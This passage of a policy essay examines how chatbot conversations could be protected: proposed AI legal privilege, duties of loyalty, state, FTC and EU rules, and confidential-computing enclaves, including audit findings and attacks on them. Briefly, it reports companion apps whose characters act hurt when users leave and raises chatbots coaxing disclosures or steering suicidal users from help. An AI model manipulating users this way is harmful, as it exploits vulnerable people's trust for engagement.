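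A better argument is about fairness and dignity. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) describes the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried's theory that a privilege is justified because it gives people a private space to think through their troubles with an expert, whether or not they would have spoken anyway. On that view, it matters that people who can pay for a therapist have this private space, while people who can't may have only a chatbot. The *Jaffee* majority gave some weight to this kind of inequality when it extended the psychotherapist privilege to social workers, noting that social workers' clients often included people too poor to see a psychiatrist.

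### The case against

The fullest case against legal confidentiality for chatbot conversations is *Against an AI Privilege*, by Ira Robbins, a law professor at American University. Robbins argues that these conversations lack all four features that he says recognised privileges have: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of secrecy on the person who hears the confidence, a communication made for the protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence.

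His first objection is that the law protects relationships, not functions. A calculator does some of an accountant's work, but nobody proposes a privilege for calculators. A therapist can lose their licence and, after *Tarasoff*, has a duty to act when a patient is dangerous. A chatbot has no licence and no professional duty to anyone.

This argument works better against a privilege created by judges than against one created by legislators. Scalia complained in his dissent that states had given privileges to many occupations, including licensed private detectives in Michigan. A law can also put duties on the company even though the software cannot owe any. The history of social workers suggests how a chatbot privilege might develop. When advisers to the federal courts first proposed a psychotherapist privilege in 1972, they left out social workers, and only 12 states regulated the profession.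 By 1996 every state did, and the Supreme Court included social workers in the privilege. Regulating the profession before granting the privilege is a reasonable order for chatbot companies too.

I expect most users would object to commercial reuse of their chats if they knew the terms. Robbins points out that a provider's privacy promises are contracts it can change. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* adds that it is hard to justify hiding chats from courts and opposing parties while the company examines them for training or advertising. It suggests that a credible privilege might require providers to be legally forbidden, or technically unable, to read protected conversations.

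Roth and Wexler think training matters less than this. The legal test for confidentiality is whether the client took reasonable steps to keep the communication private, and the law does not expect clients to study an online service's fine print. They also doubt that a trained model would reveal an identified person's secrets to others. Those are good reasons not to penalize the user for the provider's terms, but they don't answer the complaint that the provider would profit from material that even a judge could not see. A legislature could address that complaint by making the privilege conditional on the provider giving up the right to use the material this way.

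Scope is a more practical problem. People use one chatbot for recipes, code, marriage troubles and legal advice, often in the same conversation, and Robbins thinks courts could not sort these purposes at the scale of the internet. He also objects to "therapy mode" buttons because people would relabel their chats. Even if courts had to sort only the tiny fraction of chats that come up in lawsuits, as a defender could argue, a large case could still take a lot of work. If 1% of the 20 million conversations in the New York Times case had a plausible claim to privilege, checking those 200,000 chats at two minutes each would take about 6,700 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person. The people who wrote the chats were not parties to the case, so someone would also have to decide whether the provider could or must claim the privilege for them.

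Robbins also warns of laundering, in which people pass incriminating material through a chatbot to hide it. This would mostly fail for existing documents, because a privilege protects a communication and not the facts or documents behind it. A manager who pastes an old email into a chat would still have to produce the email. The risk is greater for new material. A manager who used to plan by email, where an opponent could obtain the messages, might plan with a chatbot instead. Roth and Wexler note that whoever claims a privilege has to prove that it applies, and that courts already refuse to protect communications that further a crime or fraud. These rules would catch some abuses but require more hearings.

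Privilege could also protect the provider from its users and their victims. Robbins fears that it would "entrench corporate opacity". If the user holds the privilege, as a patient does, a user who sues OpenAI can waive it, but a user's victims cannot. Lawyer-client privilege survives the client's death. If chatbot privilege did too, the families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting might have needed an exception to use the shooter's chats, which are the central evidence of what OpenAI's systems had flagged.

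Robbins would prefer laws that limit how long providers keep sensitive chats and what else they use them for, with a narrow route to disclosure under a judge's supervision. Judges could also use redactions and protective orders. This approach would serve most users better than a privilege would, because most never face an opposing lawyer. Users who do would get less protection, because judges would weigh disclosure case by case, which the majority in *Jaffee* rejected as too unpredictable.

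#### What existing law might already cover

Roth and Wexler argue that courts don't need a new privilege for chatbot conversations about legal problems. The lawyer-client privilege already extends to outsiders, such as interpreters and accountants, who are "necessary, or at least highly useful" to getting legal advice. The lawyer doesn't have to choose the outsider, since a client can bring her own interpreter. So the privilege might cover a defendant who uses a chatbot to organise the facts before meeting an overworked public defender, but it would not cover someone idly seeking a second opinion. Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner, whose chats with Claude a judge refused to protect, might have lost under this test too.

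*Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) proposes giving people who represent themselves the strong protection that lawyers' own legal opinions receive, and extending it to the AI's replies. As a fallback, judges could exclude such chats under their general power to keep out evidence that would be more prejudicial than useful.

None of this helps a person who was only talking about her life. The protection also depends on having a lawyer or a lawsuit, and most confessions are made before there is either.

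### One sentence in Arizona

Kolodin's one-sentence bill, the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026), proposed that a person's communication with an artificial intelligence be privileged if the person would have been entitled to privilege when seeking the same advice from a human professional. The bill did not define artificial intelligence or address what the provider could do with the chat.

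The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026) lists the existing privileges that the bill would have extended to chatbot conversations, which cover lawyers, doctors, clergy hearing a confession and behavioural health professionals. Four Republicans and a Democrat sponsored the bill, and the House passed it by 53 votes to 4 on 23 February 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee held it without a vote on 11 March, and it died on 14 June, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

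Three invented chats show what Arizona judges would have had to work out.

A woman in Phoenix tells a chatbot that she has felt empty for weeks and asks what to do. If she had told a therapist, the conversation would probably have been legally privileged. Snell & Wilmer's *Arizona Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of the Behavioral Health Professional Privilege* (2026) explains when the state's highest court recognizes this privilege. There must be a professional relationship, and the person must speak in confidence to get care and treat the conversation as confidential afterwards. She must also reasonably believe that she is consulting a professional, given the kind of service, the length of the conversation and any warnings beforehand. The court denied the privilege to someone who had spoken briefly, once, and against her will with a social worker who warned her that the talk was not confidential.

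A chatbot company's notice that staff may review chats looks a lot like that warning. The woman is protected if the judge imagines her talking to an ordinary therapist, but she may not be if the judge imagines a therapist who had first handed her OpenAI's help page. The bill required judges to imagine a professional in place of the chatbot, but it didn't specify which of the surrounding facts, such as the company's notice, should change too.

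Suppose she then says that she has pills and intends to take them tonight. An Arizona therapist might have a duty to inform the authorities, and the privilege does not cover cases where that duty applies. If so, she would lose her protection in court because of a duty a therapist would have had, even though the bill gave the chatbot's provider no duty to help her.

A man might ask a chatbot how to burn down his own shop without the insurer finding out. Attorney-client privilege doesn't cover advice on committing a future crime or fraud, so if the law treated chatbots like lawyers, the chat could be used as evidence. If he instead wrote that he kept thinking about the fire and was frightened of himself, he would be saying something people tell therapists. A therapist's privilege might cover that message, even if it contained the same plan, unless the danger to others was clear and imminent.

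Users could more easily claim confidentiality for what they disclosed about past crimes. The Missouri student who asked ChatGPT about the damaged cars was asking the kind of question people ask a lawyer. Under a rule like Arizona's, he would have had a decent argument for keeping his confession out of court. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether one thinks he deserved the protection a richer or more careful student would have got by calling a lawyer.

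**A conversation can mix legal questions with unrelated ones.** For example, a tenant might ask how long to braise a shoulder of lamb, and then whether she must tell her landlord that she broke a window. Courts already deal with emails that combine business and legal advice, usually by blacking out the legal part or asking what the main purpose was. Blacking out the legal part here would protect only the question about the window. The recipe request could still be used as evidence, for instance if she claimed that an injury had left her unable to cook. A stored memory would be harder to divide. If the chatbot saved a note that she "is in a dispute with her landlord and cooks for eight on Sundays", a judge would have to decide whether the note was part of the privileged conversation or a separate record made by the company.

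A privilege would not have stopped the police from seizing the chats in any of the three cases, because it does not block a valid search warrant, though it can limit what investigators may read or use afterwards. Roth and Wexler report that in June 2026 a federal court in New York rejected an attempt by a defendant named Kim to block a warrant for ChatGPT prompts by claiming privilege. The Arizona bill would also have had little force in federal courts, which apply a state's privileges only where state law decides the claim, so it would not have affected a federal prosecution like Heppner's.

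The bill was deliberately short, and courts do often build doctrine from short texts, but chatbot users could not have predicted which chats it protected. In *Jaffee*, the Supreme Court refused to let judges balance interests because that would have created the same uncertainty.

### A duty of loyalty

Another approach is to place legal duties on the company. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2016 that firms which collect sensitive data from people who depend on them should be "information fiduciaries". The law requires a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, to act in another person's interest. Balkin would give online companies duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty that vary with the service they offer. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed barring companies from processing data or designing products in ways that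 conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

A duty of loyalty fits chatbots better than it fitted the search engines and social networks that Balkin began with, because people talk to a chatbot as if it were an adviser. It would apply to the companion apps that De Freitas and his colleagues studied, whose characters act hurt when the user says goodbye. It would also apply to a provider that used a confession about gambling to choose a casino advert, even if its privacy policy disclosed the practice, because consent in the small print is not normally a defence to disloyalty.

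Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. If the company makes money by keeping people's attention and selling it to advertisers, a duty to users must either give way to those duties or forbid most of the business. A doctor has no comparable conflict with her patients. Khan and Pozen also feared that the flattering title of fiduciary would distract lawmakers from breaking up or restructuring dominant companies.

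Balkin replied that shareholders can't require directors to break the law, so a legal duty to users would limit how the company may seek profit. I find this convincing as a matter of company law, but it doesn't resolve the harder part of the objection, that judges would have to decide how much attention-seeking is disloyal. The conflict also varies by provider. A provider funded by subscriptions has less reason to exploit a confession than one that sells advertisements, although a subscription companion app still profits from a lonely user who cannot leave.

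A loyalty duty would do little against a subpoena. Even lawyers must hand over confidential but unprivileged material when a court orders it. At most, a loyal provider would keep less data, tell the user about the demand and contest it if it was too broad.

### Rules and orders already in force

Utah has the most specific American law on chats about mental health. Its 2025 statute, HB 452, forbids suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information or messages, with exceptions such as when a user consents to send them to a clinician. Suppliers also may not use what a person types to choose which advertisements to show. The statute covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist and that the company presents, or a reasonable person would see, as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. It therefore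 does not protect most of the people in the surveys above, who confide in general chatbots.

Most other state laws deal with safety. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI when they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for handling suicidal messages. New York has similar requirements. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in 2025, so a company there cannot openly offer the service that a therapist's privilege would cover. A company could follow SB 243 exactly and still face a class action under wiretapping law for recording conversations without proper consent, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026).

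The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without a law specific to chatbots. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, the online therapy service, of promising people that their sign-up answers would stay private, then sharing data about them with companies including Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and accept a ban on sharing health data for advertising. The agency brought comparable cases against the drug discount service GoodRx and the telehealth company Cerebral. BetterHelp's clients had real therapists and legal privilege, but that privilege didn't stop the company from sharing their data for advertising.

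These orders bind only the companies they name. A deception case generally needs a broken promise, so a chatbot provider that reserves broad rights in its policy is harder to accuse of deception than one that promises too much. In September 2025 the FTC began a study by ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots and use personal information from the conversations. Such studies sometimes lead to prosecutions.

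The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from processing data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion or political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule also covers information from which someone could deduce such a fact, like a spouse's name that reveals sexual orientation. This matters for chatbots because much of what users' messages reveal about them is inferred. The rule is hard to enforce, however, because a provider may not know that a message about tablets and sleeplessness is health data until its software has already processed it.

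Italy's data protection authority has applied the regulation to Replika, a companion chatbot. It blocked the app from processing Italians' data in February 2023 and fined its developer, Luka, €5 million in 2025, a large sum for a small company. The authority found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no effective way of keeping children out. The decision did not establish a rule against apps encouraging users to fall in love with them.

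Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, either by using manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A companion app that persuades a user to stay ten more minutes probably wouldn't meet that threshold for harm, but one that steers a suicidal user away from help might. The listed vulnerabilities don't include loneliness or grief, so a regulator would have to rely on the wider ban on manipulative techniques in those cases.

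### Newer bills

By early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). Members of Congress have since introduced several federal bills, none of which appears to have become law.

The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Ed Markey in March, has the strictest data rules. It would ban companies from profiling minors, advertising to them in chatbots, training on their data or designing chatbots with manipulative features that maximise engagement, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). Companies could use a minor's data only to reply or to address a safety issue. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes a bill that would rely more on parents, giving them tools to limit features and protect their children's privacy. This approach could make things worse for a teenager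 who uses a chatbot because it will not tell her parents.

Adults would gain most from the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), which Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced in July. It would impose privacy and security rules directly on chatbot providers, whatever the user's age. A narrower bill by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Mary Gay Scanlon would ban the sale of sensitive health and location data, including data collected through AI services, according to eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026). The large providers already promise not to sell chats, so this bill would mainly make that promise legally binding and extend it to smaller apps that haven't made it.

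The measures differ in which of the three harms they reach:

| Measure | Profiling | Manipulation | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege (Arizona's HB 2410) | No | No | Yes, mainly in state courts |
| Duty of loyalty | Yes, where it works against the user | Yes | Slightly, if the provider keeps less |
| Utah's HB 452 | Yes, for sales and advertising by therapy apps | Only through advertising | No |
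| FTC orders | Yes, for the company named | Mostly broken promises | No |
| EU data protection law | Yes, if regulators enforce it | Indirectly | Slightly, through deletion |
| EU AI Act's ban | No | Yes, above a high threshold of harm | No |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Yes, for minors | Yes, for minors | No |
| People-First Chatbot Act | Yes | Partly, through rules on deceptive practices | No |

Only the privilege addresses the use of conversations in court, and it does nothing about the other two harms. If I had to choose one measure for the average user, I would choose a strict limit on reuse that covered general chatbots as well as therapy apps, because reuse by providers can affect far more people than lawsuits do. A narrow privilege could then cover therapeutic conversations with providers that accept such a limit.

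NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes technology companies trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. The federal government has also pressed states to hold back on regulating AI. JD Supra reports that an executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and that in February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislators that a different AI bill was "unfixable".

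Limits on how long a provider keeps chats would also reduce legal exposure, since a provider can't hand over chats it no longer has. But Christakis points out that a government's preservation request can quietly override a user's choice to delete chats or use temporary ones. Judges can do the same in a civil case, as they did in the New York Times lawsuit.

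## Building chatbots that the provider cannot read

A preservation order has little effect on a provider that never had a readable copy of the chat. Such a provider also can't train on the chat, use it to choose advertisements, leak it or give it to an opponent's lawyer. Christakis calls most of today's protections "promise-based", because they depend on policies that the provider can rewrite, and he wants technical limits to replace some of the promises.

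WhatsApp's servers relay messages between two people but cannot read them, because only the two phones hold the keys. This end-to-end encryption does not transfer directly to a chatbot, where the recipient is a language model that needs readable text and usually more computing power than a phone has. Engineers can either run the model on the user's own device or build a part of the server that the provider cannot see into.

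### Running the model at home

Someone with a high-end laptop can download an open model and run it there, so no company receives the chats or has a log to hand over. Blockworks' *Your chatbot keeps receipts* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, found that such models could manage only basic tasks, like summarising a document. The strongest downloadable models do much better but need computers that few households own.

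A model on the user's device offers the best institutional privacy of any chatbot, but it may do less for social privacy. If the man with the headaches used one on the family laptop, his wife might find the conversation there.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing means processing data inside hardware that the operator of the machine cannot look into. Engineers call the protected part of the server a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the system behind WhatsApp's private AI features. If the man sent his message through it, this would happen:

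1. His phone obtains a credential proving that it runs the genuine app, without revealing whose phone it is. It then connects through Fastly, an outside company, which removes his internet address before passing the encrypted request to Meta.
2. Meta's software chooses a server without knowing who he is. Someone who had tampered with one machine therefore could not steer him to it.
3. The server's processor computes a fingerprint of the software it is running, a short code that would change if the software changed. It signs the fingerprint with a key that comes from a secret inside the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
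4. His phone checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and checks that Cloudflare, another outside company, has recorded the fingerprint in a log. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. His phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that only the phone and the enclave hold. Software in the enclave decrypts the message, the model writes a reply, and the software encrypts the reply for his phone.
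6. The enclave discards the text and writes nothing to disk. When he sends his next message, his phone has to send the whole conversation again.

For some features, messages may travel directly over Meta's network after the second step, and Meta may then see his internet address. Meta would learn that he had used the service, but not what he wrote.

The attestation shows only which software is running, so someone still has to inspect that software. Meta says it releases the code to eligible researchers but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. So researchers might be able to confirm that a chat cannot leave the enclave, but not whether Meta had instructed the model to be flattering or inquisitive. Even if nobody else can read the chats, a chatbot could still coax people into saying more than they meant to, although the provider would gain much less from it.

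### What companies offer

Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced on 13 May 2026 that Incognito Chat would roll out gradually on WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. The company had used the same system for about a year to summarise WhatsApp messages and help people write them. Users have to choose the new mode, and ordinary chats with Meta AI still reach Meta in readable form. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), Incognito Chat handles only text, and closing the app or locking the phone ends the session.

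| | Ordinary chat | Temporary chat | Incognito Chat | Model on one's own device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider read it? | Yes | Yes | No, if the design works | No |
| What could a court get from the provider? | The chat | The chat, until the provider deletes it | Little beyond the fact of use | Nothing |
| Is there a history? | Yes | Not normally | No | Only on the device |
| Could staff notice a threat? | Yes | Yes | Only if the user reports the chat | No |

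Apple introduced a comparable system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It sends requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to Apple's own servers, which are supposed to keep no data and show none to staff. For its new Siri, Apple appears to be combining this system with Google's Gemini models and confidential computing service, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green's post *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). Green points out that the "context" Apple wants Siri to use is the raw data of a person's life, including their email and text messages.

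Anthropic has published a paper on designing confidential systems for AI. Barczentewicz's *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* discusses a post by OpenAI's security chief about protecting ChatGPT conversations. Christakis and Swire argue in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) that Apple and Meta have already shown that the engineering works for a mass market, but they leave open whether the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok will follow.

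Some smaller services also advertise private AI, and their claims need checking. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar tested the attestations of one such service, Venice. He found that the service might log fragments of failed requests, and that its attestation did not show whether someone had installed a key giving them full control of the enclave. He still considered the attestation much better evidence than an ordinary privacy promise.

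### Audits and attacks

The security firm Trail of Bits examined Meta's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the server loaded some settings after the chip had fingerprinted the software. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to add a program that copied every message, and the phone's checks would still have passed. In another, the attestation included no proof that it was recent. Anyone who broke into one enclave once could have reused its attestation indefinitely to impersonate Meta's service.

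Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four before launch, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Meta chose not to address the other eight, which were minor. The auditors concluded that enclaves can make private AI possible, but only if engineers get hundreds of details right. A second firm, NCC Group (2025), reviewed the message-summary feature. Christakis and Swire report that NCC Group confirmed from the source code that the system kept no messages, but noted that users' anonymity depends on Meta and Fastly not working together. Both firms did their reviews in 2025, before Incognito Chat existed.

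TechRepublic reports that in May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of Cloudflare's log and found that 30 were still at their first entry and 10 had none. Meta says it updates its basic server software weekly, so some sections should have later entries. This suggests that outsiders could not yet use the log as intended, but it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

The hardware has weaknesses too. Meta admits that the graphics chips running its models do not encrypt their memory or the links between them. It relies partly on the speed of those links and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. Christakis and Swire cite TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers defeated enclaves by tapping the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Such an attack requires physical access to the machine, which a remote hacker would find hard to get,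 but Meta runs the data centre. Trail of Bits says Meta had to add controls over which processors its system trusts.

A determined insider might therefore still get in, but secretly modifying servers is far harder to do, and to pass off as routine, than opening a database. For the man with the headaches, the more likely threats are a contractor reviewing his conversations, an advertising system or a lawyer's request, and an enclave protects him well against all three.

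### Sealed Mode

Encryption limits who can read a chat, but a good service also needs rules for how chats are used. Christakis proposes Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled space inside a chatbot for topics such as health and wellbeing. The provider would not train on chats there or use them for advertising, and would delete them quickly. Any personalisation would stay inside the space. Staff could read the chats only under narrow rules that leave an audit trail, and technical barriers such as encryption would back up these rules.

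The main thing Sealed Mode adds to Incognito Chat is the ability to return to a conversation. A woman with a difficult pregnancy could resume the same conversation two months later without her history reaching the rest of the chatbot. Incognito Chat would not have kept the conversation after she locked her phone. Christakis and Swire consider Meta's Incognito Chat stricter than Sealed Mode on this point, but with a real disadvantage for users. They suggest that a phone could store the memory instead, or that engineers might find a way for an enclave to retain it.

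Christakis's original proposal lets staff read chats under narrow safety exceptions, while Meta's staff can see an Incognito Chat only if the user reports it. A provider that can make exceptions can step in when someone is in danger, but a court might also be able to order it to produce the chat.

### What stays exposed

The user's phone is still the easiest place to get a chat. If the Missouri student who asked ChatGPT about the cars he had damaged had used Incognito Chat, the officer who searched his phone would probably have found no conversation. But people take screenshots, and someone looking over the user's shoulder can read the screen. WhatsApp may later let users save these chats, according to *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*. A saved history would be useful to users, but anyone who unlocked the phone could read it.

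Connected tools take information out of the enclave. When Meta AI searches the web, Meta says it does not link the search to the user's identity, and users can turn searching off. But the search engine still receives the query, and "headaches nausea three weeks" reveals the symptoms. A future assistant that booked the man a doctor's appointment would have to give the clinic his name. The enclave cannot control what the clinic or the search company does with the information.

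The provider can also change the design. Meta writes the WhatsApp app that checks the attestation, so an update could weaken the check, though researchers who study the app might notice. Meta removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram messages five days before it launched Incognito Chat, saying that few people used the encryption. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that companies could weaken their safeguards under government pressure or for business reasons. A law requiring providers to keep the protection, or at least to give notice before removing it, would help.

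### The threat that nobody at the company can see

The main objection to chatbots that the provider cannot read is that the provider cannot step in when a user plans to harm someone. OpenAI could report the Florida man who planned to murder his ex-girlfriend because its staff could read his chats, whereas Meta would have had nothing to report if he had used Incognito Chat. Christakis, who proposed Sealed Mode, accepts this limitation.

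Some safety measures still work when the provider cannot read the chats. The model can refuse to explain how to build a bomb, because it keeps its training when it runs in the enclave. Classifiers can run there too, and can trigger a refusal or a helpline number. Meta says it designed its system so that the company cannot infer a classifier's result, even from the amount of data passing between programs. A suicidal adult could therefore get much the same reply as in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's stated policy on police reports does not cover people who threaten only themselves, so making chats unreadable may weaken protection against suicide less than the objection implies.

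The loss is greater when someone threatens another person, because software in the enclave can respond only to the user. It can refuse to help the man in Florida but cannot warn the woman. Classifiers also miss ambiguous requests, threats presented as fiction, and plans that emerge over many messages. Incognito Chat keeps no memory between sessions, so a warning sign in one session cannot affect the replies in the next.

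Meta also cannot learn from the real conversations its classifiers get wrong unless users report them, and a person in crisis is unlikely to report a reply for missing the signs. It can also test the classifiers on invented chats. The enclave could release daily totals of how often the classifiers act, which would reveal trends without exposing anyone's words but would not show which alarms were correct.

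Swire and his co-authors have long argued that encryption hinders police less than they claim, because they can use location records, phone data and many other sources. But in the Florida case, OpenAI's report led officers to the other evidence.

Engineers could program the enclave to release a chat when a classifier detected a grave threat, and researchers could check the published software to confirm that it did nothing more. As with flags for suicide risk, false alarms could outnumber real ones, and each would expose a harmless person's chat. Governments might also press for the classifier to flag more subjects. Green's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (Cryptography Engineering, 2025) describes European proposals to have machines scan virtually every private message.

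#### Safety duties and liability

New York already requires operators of companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A classifier running in an enclave could do both, because the law requires operators to direct users to help, not to alert the authorities. But an operator that could not read the conversations would find it harder to prove that the classifier worked.

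Unreadable chats also protect the company legally. Families suing over a death often argue that the provider knew, or should have known, about the danger. With no record, Meta would have little actual knowledge of it, and the families would lose evidence like the chats at the centre of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Christakis and Swire think courts would have to look instead at how the company designed and tested its safety software.

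However, encryption may not spare a company from lawsuits. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over its safety promises, arguing that encryption on WhatsApp limited the company's ability to act on reports of abuse, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate*.

Companies publish so little about their referrals that nobody outside them can say how many deaths or attacks monitoring prevents. Without those figures, the known harms of storing readable chats are a good reason to offer adults an unreadable mode alongside the ordinary one, with safety checks that outsiders have tested. The case is weaker for teenagers, because the provider could not alert a suicidal user's parents, although some teenagers would choose the unreadable mode for that reason.
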